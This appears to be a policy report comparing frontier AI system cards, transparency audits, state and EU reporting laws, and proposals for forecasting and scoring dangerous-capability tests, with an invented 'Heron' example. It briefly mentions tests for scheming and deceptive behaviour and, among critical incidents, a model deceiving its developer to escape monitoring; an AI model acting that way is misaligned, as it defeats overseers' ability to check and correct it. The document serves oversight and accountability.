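- **Sample questions.** Developers may worry about revealing dangerous information or letting answers leak into training data. A single question with the sensitive parts removed would carry little of either risk.
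- **Full elicitation conditions.** The cards give some basics, but not enough to judge whether testers got close to the model's best performance. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the setup can matter.
- **Conditions that would overturn the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a different decision. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" inside the company.

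The comparison covers three cards and one kind of danger, and cards have become longer since. Developers have also filled some of the gaps. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gives a suggested threshold of 50% for a protein-binding test on which the model scored 0.4%, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*. But Mowshowitz also found a new omission. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Pro, which uses much more computing power per answer, did far better than GPT-5.4 on many dangerous-capability tests, and left out results for GPT-5.4-Pro. Without those results, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the extra computing power.

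### What the wider audits found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, based on everything each company discloses about its main model. Of these indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems. The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

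Companies did comparatively well at reporting that they had tested their models, but they rarely gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers couldn't judge how much this contamination had raised the scores.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution for this reason. Six companies lost points between the two editions, 15.5 on average, and Meta and Mistral account for 71% of the total loss.

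The researchers also had to compile the information for six companies in 2025, including Anthropic and Mistral, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so Mistral's 37-point fall may be partly because it didn't submit one. Meta submitted a report but still lost 29 points. Stanford (2025) notes that Meta had published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

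The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded which dangerous-capability tests eight companies had disclosed for their main models by late 2025.

| Area | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Yes | Yes | Claimed, without methods | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated AI research | Yes | No | No | No |
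| Scheming and misalignment | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only three companies disclosed any test of automated AI research, the ability at the centre of the dispute over Mythos 5.2 a year later.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on what they had published or told the institute in a survey by June 3, 2026. On risk assessment, which includes uplift studies and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts chose their own weights for the six indicators in this category, so a reader can't tell from a C+ what was missing.

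*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores models' public documentation automatically. Its software searches the web for public documents about a model. Three language models then label each item of information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label counts. Items about safety tests make up 25% of the score and items about critical risks another 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

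The largest losses were for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 points available (four per model), or about 74%. They lost 62% of the points for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 58% for child safety. The models are a broad mix, and many are far from the frontier.

The Atlas is a promising way to monitor many models cheaply, but there is some reason to doubt its exact scores. Mamirov and colleagues describe a framework of 23 subsections, though their table lists 36. They also don't report checking the language models' labels against human judgements.

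More disclosure doesn't automatically make models easier to compare. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom collected 22 cards for the newsletter Free Systems and tried to fit the most useful parts of each onto something the size of a trading card (*Model cards...collect 'em all?*). The originals ran to about 476,000 words, or around 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Yet the comparison found that two long cards may have few results in common, because developers run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings.

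Shortening the cards can also remove context that readers need. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which now covers 28 models from nine developers, lists GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9. That is the result with the custom setup, and a reader who compared it with another company's standard score would be badly misled.

### Why the audits disagree

In December 2025 xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index and about 80% in the Atlas. The scores differ partly because the index used Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for the newer Grok 4.1. The weighting also differs, with 70 of the index's 100 points going to how a company builds its model and what happens after release, and almost half of the Atlas score going to risks and safety tests.

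The Future of Life Institute's findings fall in between. xAI disclosed tests in three of the four areas, but didn't connect its chemical, biological or cybersecurity results to any level in a safety framework. In July 2026 the institute still complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations. The most likely explanation for all these results is that xAI's cards cover many safety topics, some of them thinly, and include little about how it builds its models.

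Auditors can also disagree about what a card contains, which makes a tick in a table weaker evidence than it looks. The institute's table lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as having human and expert baselines for its chemical and biological tests, but Reed and colleagues found no human expert comparison there. They may have read different versions of the card, or the institute may have counted something that Reed and colleagues did not.

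Scoring a disclosure only as present or absent hides how detailed it is. Meta wrote in its Llama 4 card that experts had tested whether the model could help people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but it gave no methods. A yes-or-no audit would have to give Meta the same score as either a company that published ten pages or one that published nothing. STREAM's three-point scale reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

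When a system card omits a test, the developer may have skipped it or may have run it and kept the result private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true.

Even a complete and truthful description can leave readers with the wrong impression. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made no attacks on outside systems in the company's test, and would rightly have received credit for reporting this under a checklist. But readers couldn't have learned from the checklist that UK AISI would get a different result from a similar test.

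### Late and missing cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until mid-April. It explained that the first release was experimental. The longer card that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated June 27, three months after people started using the model. British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments to release such documents.

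Calling a model "experimental" is a poor excuse for the delay. The label may lead users to expect faults, but it doesn't make the model any less able to help someone plan an attack. Google could have published its early results and marked them as provisional.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. This argument has some merit for dangerous capabilities if the company has already found that a stronger model falls below its thresholds. But a weaker model can still be easier to manipulate or more likely to give harmful advice, and system cards are partly meant to report these problems. The exemption also lets the developer decide which of its own models count as frontier models.

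xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and its model card is dated August 20, six weeks later. xAI doesn't appear to have given a public explanation for the gap. By then many users had already decided whether to rely on the model, so the card could only help them reconsider.

By 2026, critics had shifted from faulting xAI for missing system cards to faulting it for cards with too little detail. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with any kind of extensive documentation, although xAI had published cards for several earlier versions.

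The more important gap in 2026 concerns models that the public can't use. A system card normally accompanies a release, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months without publishing one. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's Model 4, which was newer than Mythos 5.2, through METR's investigation, and of OpenAI's strongest model in November from a published loss figure. Neither company was late by its own rules, but most of the danger from AI speeding up AI research comes from internal use. The law increasingly determines what developers must publish about such models and what happens if they don't.

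### Forecasts, confidence and reversal conditions in the newest cards

Three of STREAM's requirements matter especially for judging how well a developer forecasts: predictions about future performance, measures of uncertainty, and the evidence that would have overturned the conclusion. Judging by the passages Mowshowitz quotes in his reviews, the three major system cards of autumn 2026 still do poorly on all three, to varying degrees.

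Google's statement that it "cannot rule out" Gemini 4 Argon approaching certain levels is the hardest to test. Google was more precise in 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical capability level. If readers know the number behind such a threshold, they can check whether a model is in fact "approaching" a level.

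In the quoted determination on self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI doesn't give a deciding score or say how confident it was about either model. Readers can't tell whether Sol missed High narrowly or by a wide margin.

Anthropic gives readers the most information for evaluating its conclusions. It published a confidence interval for its research speed-up and a numerical threshold to compare it with, which let Mowshowitz challenge the company's conclusion in detail. But for its CB-2 decision, it ​published neither a probability nor a score that would have reversed the decision.

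None of the three cards appears to state what score the developer expected before testing, or what it expects its next model to score. Publishing these forecasts would reveal little to an attacker and would give readers a record to judge the developer by. The clearest forecast from any of the three companies that autumn was in Anthropic's S-1, written for prospective shareholders.

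## What the law requires developers to publish

The three US state laws on frontier models, in California, New York and Illinois, require developers to publish reports on new models but not to forecast the models' abilities. A developer could probably satisfy these laws with a document much shorter and vaguer than the system cards that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already publish. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a forecast. It asks developers to estimate when they will reach their next level of risk, but they give the estimate to a regulator and may never publish it.

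### California's transparency report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs, counting both pretraining and post-training. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys such a model. The report gives the developer's web address, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which describes how capable or dangerous the model is.

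Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk under their own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- any other steps they took to follow the framework for that model

A system card counts as the transparency report if it contains all the required information. The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Tests for hallucinations or bad mental health advice mostly address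 risks outside this definition.

Because the law requires only summaries, a few sentences might be enough. A developer could write that it tested the model against its biology threshold, found that the model fell below it, and used one outside tester. It wouldn't have to name the tests, explain how it elicited the model's capabilities, give margins of error, or say what result would have changed its conclusion. SB 53's opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its rules set no standard for the tests and only encourage developers to follow best practice.

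SB 53 is stricter about timing. Google explained its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental, but SB 53 has no exception for models that a company calls experimental. xAI's six-week delay in publishing a model card for Grok 4 would also break the law today if the model was above the compute threshold.

That threshold may exempt many current models. Anthropic's chief architect has said that most of the company's 2026 models fall below it, and if he counts training compute the way SB 53 does, the law didn't require Anthropic to publish reports on those models. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition.

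Developers also have some control over when an updated model needs a new report. The law requires one for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

### Internal use and misleading statements

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A model that only employees use therefore needs no public report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

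The public can't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. They may also arrive late, because they are quarterly and a model's whole period of internal use could fall between two of them. For example, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its card came out.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption probably wouldn't protect a developer that declared a model below a threshold despite having test results that clearly showed it was above.

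A company is much safer writing "we cannot rule out", though the phrase could still be misleading if the company privately thought the danger was very likely. The rule gives developers little legal reason to avoid forecasts, because an honest and reasonable forecast should be exempt even if it turns out to be wrong.

A large developer's safety framework is also binding, because the state can penalise the developer for breaking it. A developer that promised in its framework to state an expected score before each round of tests would have to do so. But the risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change the framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's rewording of CB-2 in May 2026 would have needed a justification if it changed the threshold, but Anthropic says it was only a clarification, which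 may not need one.

### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

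New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle each topic, while California's requires them to describe only how they approach it. This small difference could matter if a regulator thinks a framework is too vague.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The office receives the confidential summaries about internal use and must agree to any schedule for them other than a quarterly one. It can also write rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could therefore probably require forecasts or margins of error without a new law.

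Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats California's requirements for the transparency report and for confidential summaries about internal use. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the other two states don't require this. A machine-readable format would make it easier to collect and compare results across companies, although the summaries can still be just as vague.

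The more important addition is an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require this. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the documents the developer published and any other material it reasonably needs. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

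An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see a developer's private assessment and can check whether the public summary matches it. Outsiders have had no such right before. METR, for example, saw confidential evidence about Anthropic's research because Anthropic agreed to show it.

But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, and the law doesn't say how good the tests must be. In a case like Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the exercises and followed its procedure, but would have no legal standard for deciding whether a feasibility score of 3 out of 10 was low enough.

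All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Those reports are confidential too. The states will publish only anonymised totals and similar information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so readers won't be able to check a developer's forecasts against its incidents.

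### The forecast in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways.

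A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework with its own "systemic risk tiers", which work like capability thresholds. For each risk that has tiers, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer may draw on surveys and forecasts it makes with other companies. It must also justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

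If OpenAI used the levels in its Preparedness Framework as its tiers, it would have to estimate when it will have a model at Critical in AI self-improvement, where GPT-6.2 Astra is at High. In cybersecurity, its models are already at Critical, the top level, so it would have nothing to forecast unless it added a higher tier. If Anthropic used its own thresholds, it would have to estimate when a model will pass CB-2.

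The code requires a forecast that a regulator could compare with what happens, but it sets no limit on how wide the range can be. The 2025 forecast for RE-Bench had an interval of almost eight years. The estimate also concerns a tier, so a developer doesn't have to predict any particular model's scores.

Estimates can also go out of date. Signatories must keep their frameworks current and review them at least once a year. At the current rate of progress, an annual update would be too slow unless developers also revised the estimate when new evidence came in.

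The code requires more detail about the tests themselves than the state laws do. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the report as detailing how the developer identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored its tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, which is close to the reversal condition that system cards usually leave out.

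One of the code's recitals also says that developers will often need to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A developer that "cannot rule out" a risk would therefore usually have to use methods that meet that standard.

Developers have to publish much less than they give the regulator. They must send the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of completing it, but they have to publish only summaries of the framework and model report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

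The requirements only partly cover internal use. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, including with quick tests at set points during development. They can define these points by, for example, training compute or the number of people with access. But the requirement to write a model report applies when a company puts a model on the market, so the company might never have to write one for a model it keeps for its own staff.

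| | Forecast | Test methods | Uncertainty | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Summary of assessments and results only | No | Confidential summaries to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, but the regulator can add reporting rules | Same as California | No | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Same as California, plus an audit of compliance | No | Same as California |
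| EU code of practice | Yes, of when the next risk tier will be passed | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, to the AI Office | Risk assessment during development, but a model report only for release |

### The White House accord and enforcement

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) summarises its four layers:

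1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

None of these layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the accord does not call for a forecast or statement of uncertainty. The accord covers models during training, earlier than the states' public reports, but outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its promise.

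The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a format for reporting tests. However, Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Of the four jurisdictions, only California and the EU could enforce reporting rules in 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. In California, only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. New York and Illinois will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of this size are unlikely to make a leading developer delay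 a release, though a lawsuit could make internal test results public.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Access is the most useful of these powers for checking capability claims, because the Commission can then run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's report.

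More rules may follow. In October, California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help supply the auditors Illinois will need in 2028. Crowell & Moring wrote later that month that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent third-party evaluation. A new federal "Super Intelligence Force" has until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

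A federal law would not automatically replace the reports that states require. According to Wilson Sonsini, California and New York let developers follow an approved federal standard instead of state rules only when reporting incidents. Illinois would let them do so for more of its requirements, but only if the federal standard also required equivalent risk assessments and independent audits. Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

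## What a system card should have to disclose

No law yet requires a developer to tell the public what it expected a model to be able to do, which result would have changed its decision, or how likely it still thinks the model is to be dangerous. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap. The proposals are mostly compatible because they cover different stages of a model's life cycle, and a developer could combine their main parts in a table of about ten rows for each dangerous capability it tests.

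### From the training plan to internal use

The earliest disclosure would come before the model exists. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks before and during training, where appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, describes what that could involve. A company would state the capability level it expects the model to reach and whether that is close to a threshold in its safety framework. It would also give the expected training dates and compute, and describe the data.

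Outsiders could check a developer's stated compute, data and training time against the abilities it expects, because scaling laws imply that these should be roughly in proportion. If a company planned to use ten times as much compute as before but expected no new abilities, a regulator would have reason to ask why. Better methods and long reinforcement learning runs have weakened the link between compute and ability, so this check now works only for large mismatches.

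An early forecast also gives other people time to prepare. Outside testers could keep staff free for the month when training ends, and a cybersecurity agency could get ready for a model that finds security holes. Belfield also proposes that companies say in advance which outside groups will test the model and for how many weeks. Such a promise would have been useful in 2025, when OpenAI reportedly gave some testers less than a week.

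Before testing starts, the developer should also explain why it thinks the tests can support a conclusion. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability: the developer has thought of all the relevant dangers, a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one, and the testers brought out everything the model can do. It lists seven for claims about future models, including that early signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for the developer to notice them and stop.

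Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications were inadequate. They think nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions, so this rule would probably stop most frontier development today. Even without a halt, the list would help readers question the assumptions behind a decision, such as that a simulated network is as hard to break into as a real one.

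In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose that testers also register their tests in advance. They reviewed 52 papers on AI evaluation and drafted a checklist, which they are now putting to experts. Before a run, testers would register their method, the score they expect and the rule for turning scores into a decision. Afterwards, they would disclose any unreported runs on other versions of the model.

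Unreported runs matter because a developer can choose which results to publish. Suppose it tests a model five times, with a standard error of five points per run, and publishes only the lowest score. On average, that score will be about six points below the model's true success rate, even though every run was fair.

Reuel and colleagues also built a website that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the published information lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders gave about 17% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. The website's field for a link to a registered plan is empty for every benchmark, though this may only mean that the software had no way to find such links.

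Readers also need to know who did the testing and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each report describe the testers' expertise, how the developer chose and paid them, how much access and time they had, and who reviewed their work. It also proposes that the report state which later changes to the model would make the results out of date.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. Only seven gave any information about access and resources, and only three about how the testers were selected and paid. A report could get full marks by disclosing that nobody had reviewed the work, so the low scores reflect missing information rather than bad testing.

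All of this could still miss a model that the developer never releases. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. They include models that are also on sale, because a public model can do sensitive work too. They would start with four items that they think offer large benefits at little cost to the company:

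- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it will do if it sees them
- broadly, how the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it uses for internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. This schedule suits internal models better than one that depends on releases. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to report on its unreleased Model 4 itself.

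### A worked entry

In this invented example, a developer has built a model called Heron and must determine whether it can break into well-defended company networks without human help, which is the capability threshold in the developer's safety framework.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast, dated March 2 | Success rate of 40% to 60%, with 80% confidence |
| Starting probability, dated March 2 | 12% chance that Heron is above the threshold |
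| Decision rule, dated March 2 | Treat Heron as above the threshold if it scores 60% or more, or if the remaining probability is above 5% |
| Test, April 20 to 27 | 400 simulated attacks on company networks, with one harmless sample task |
| Elicitation | Release checkpoint with refusals switched off, and up to 10 million tokens per task |
| Result | 216 of 400 (54%), with a 95% interval from 49% to 59% |
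| Result with half the tokens | 50% |
| Runs left out | One on a March checkpoint, which scored 41% |
| Main assumption | Real networks are at least as hard to attack as the simulated ones |
| Testers | Company staff; an outside reviewer had two weeks and a fixed fee |
| Remaining probability | 4% chance that Heron is above the threshold |
| Determination | Below the threshold |

The remaining probability comes from Bayes' rule. Out of 1,000 imagined models like Heron, the developer expects 120 to be above the threshold. It expects 80 of those to score 60% or more on this test, along with 20 of the 880 models below the threshold. The other 900 models would score less than 60%, as Heron did, and 40 of them would be above the threshold, so Heron's probability of being above it is about 4%. If Heron had scored 60% or more, the probability would have been 80 out of 100.

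Readers can check whether the numbers are consistent. The forecast leaves a 20% chance of a result outside the range, or about 10% on each side. About 100 of the 1,000 models should therefore score above 60%, the top of the range, which matches what the developer expects.

The number of tasks also matters. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that scores 83 out of 100 has an interval from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87 would not show that another model is better. If Heron's developer had used 100 tasks instead of 400, the interval around 54% would have run from 44% to 64%, and the test could not have shown that Heron was below the deciding score.

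A critic could still object to the determination because doubling the number of tokens raised Heron's score from 50% to 54%. If every further doubling added four points, an attacker with four times the developer's budget would reach 62%, which is above the deciding score. The developer should therefore run the test with a larger budget before it relies on the 4%. Nobody outside the company could have made this argument if the entry had given only the final score.

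### Scoring a record of forecasts

A developer's record of forecasts is worth scoring only if outsiders can trust the dates. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) makes 11 forward predictions, but their dates are recorded only in the research team's own files, which the paper acknowledges outsiders can't audit. A developer could instead file its forecasts with a regulator.

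A developer could also publish a hash of its forecast, one of the methods on Reuel and colleagues' checklist. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but once the developer publishes the document, anyone can compute the hash again and see whether it matches. The developer should add random text to the document before hashing it, or a competitor could try likely forecasts until one matched. It should also number its hashes, because a company that published 20 of them could otherwise reveal only the successful forecasts.

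Suppose the developer of Heron has completed five entries:

| Test | 80% interval | Result | Inside? | Deciding score | Forecast chance of reaching it | Reached? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Heron) | 40–60% | 54% | Yes | 60% | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 20–35% | 31% | Yes | 40% | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 55–75% | 81% | No | 70% | 25% | Yes | 0.5625 |
| 4 | 10–30% | 22% | Yes | 25% | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
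| 5 | 60–80% | 77% | Yes | 65% | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |

Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside their intervals. Here it is four out of five, or 80%, as expected for 80% intervals.

The Brier score measures forecasts of events that either happen or don't. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For each forecast, one takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and then averages the squares:

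Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The five squared errors add up to 0.70, so this developer scores 0.14. Test 3 accounts for 80% of the total, because the developer gave its model only a 25% chance of reaching the deciding score and the model easily passed it. Underestimating a model is the worst kind of error for safety, so readers should look at the direction of the misses as well as the average.

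Five forecasts are too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. Even a forecaster with perfectly calibrated 80% intervals has about a 12% chance of covering six or fewer results out of ten. The chance of covering 12 or fewer out of 20 is only about 3%, so a record that poor would be good evidence of overconfidence. But these calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, which may not hold for a single model. If it is better than expected at everything, all ten results could fall outside their intervals. Forecasts for several models are therefore better evidence than the same number for one.

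Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that nobody had a track record of forecasting dangerous abilities, and that there might be too few generations of models left to build one. Scoring forecasts for every test would build a record faster than scoring one decision per model.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a small trial of this sort of scoring. The researchers forecast when experimental models would suddenly acquire an ability during training. After fixing their method, they tested it once on ten new runs with a kind of model they had not used before. All ten results fell inside the forecast intervals, but that result alone is consistent with a true coverage rate as low as 74%. Another of their methods looked very strong at first but failed a preregistered test, without which they might have reported it as a success. These were simple models built for the experiment,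 so the trial supports this way of scoring more than it supports the idea that anyone can forecast a frontier model's abilities.

Heron's remaining probability of 4% is harder to score, because people may never learn whether the model was above the threshold. The developer should tie the figure to something observable, such as whether any tester gets Heron to break into a well-defended network without help within a year. The squared error would be 0.0016 if nobody does and 0.92 if someone does. Events given a 4% probability should happen about one time in 25, so outsiders would need dozens of such forecasts to tell whether the events a developer rates at 4% really happen 4% of the time or 10%.

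### What developers already publish

Developers have already published versions of several items in the entry, though never all together.

| Item | Closest published example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | OpenAI's registered forecasts of GPT-4's programming results, and later of rates of misbehaviour | Forecasts for tests of dangerous abilities |
| Elicitation | OpenAI's plots of GPT-5.6's scores at different levels of effort | Enough detail to repeat the tests |
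| Deciding score | OpenAI's suggested threshold of 50% on one biology test for GPT-5.5 | A rule for combining all the tests into a determination |
| Margin of error | Anthropic's interval for the acceleration of its research | Intervals for most other results |
| Corrections | Dated lists of changes in some of Anthropic's cards | Very little |
| Runs left out | None apparent | A complete list |
| Remaining probability | None apparent | A number for each threshold |
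| Scored record | OpenAI's comparison of 20 behaviour forecasts with real rates | A record for dangerous abilities |

Of these disclosures, developers have made the most progress on corrections. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and corrected it two days later to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort, not "max". The error was small, but someone repeating the test would need the right setting. OpenAI includes a change log in its GPT-5.6 card.

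No leading developer appears to publish a probability that a model is above a capability threshold. Developers usually describe the remaining risk in words. Anthropic, for example, wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 posed "very low alignment risk", though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. One reader might take this to mean a one-in-a-hundred chance and another a one-in-a-million chance, and no later event could show that either had misread it.

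Some of the missing items would take little extra work. Developers that compare a result with a threshold must already have some idea which scores would worry them, and they know which runs they left out. The probability and the scored record would take more effort, because someone at the company would have to make a judgement and sign it.

### Objections to disclosure

Developers rightly worry that some details of dangerous-capability tests could help attackers, but almost all of that risk comes from the tasks, the prompts and the methods that raised the score. Knowing that a developer expected a score of 40% to 60% and measured 54% would help an attacker very little. ISED suggests that testers who can't release a dataset should explain how they built and checked it, perhaps with artificial examples. The STREAM standard of McCaslin and colleagues also allows for withheld details.

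Revealing information to competitors is a more serious concern before release than after it. A model's expected capabilities, training dates and compute could reveal a company's plans and costs. Charnock and colleagues add that if a company disclosed a large shift of computing power towards its own AI research, its rivals might race to do the same. Delaying publication solves most of this problem. The developer can give the forecast to a regulator at once, publish only its hash, and reveal the full forecast at release, when rivals can test the model themselves. It could also report computing power as a trend or a rounded share instead of exact amounts.

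Developers could also write forecasts that they are sure to meet, such as "between 0% and 100%", which would do well if only interval coverage were measured. The interval score discourages this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for misses, so a lower score is better. For 80% intervals, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the interval. Heron's forecast scores 20 because its interval is 20 points wide and contains the result. The forecast of 0% to 100% would score 100. A forecast of 52% to 56% would score 4, but if the result had been 60%, it would have scored 44. On average, forecasters do best by giving the range they actually believe.

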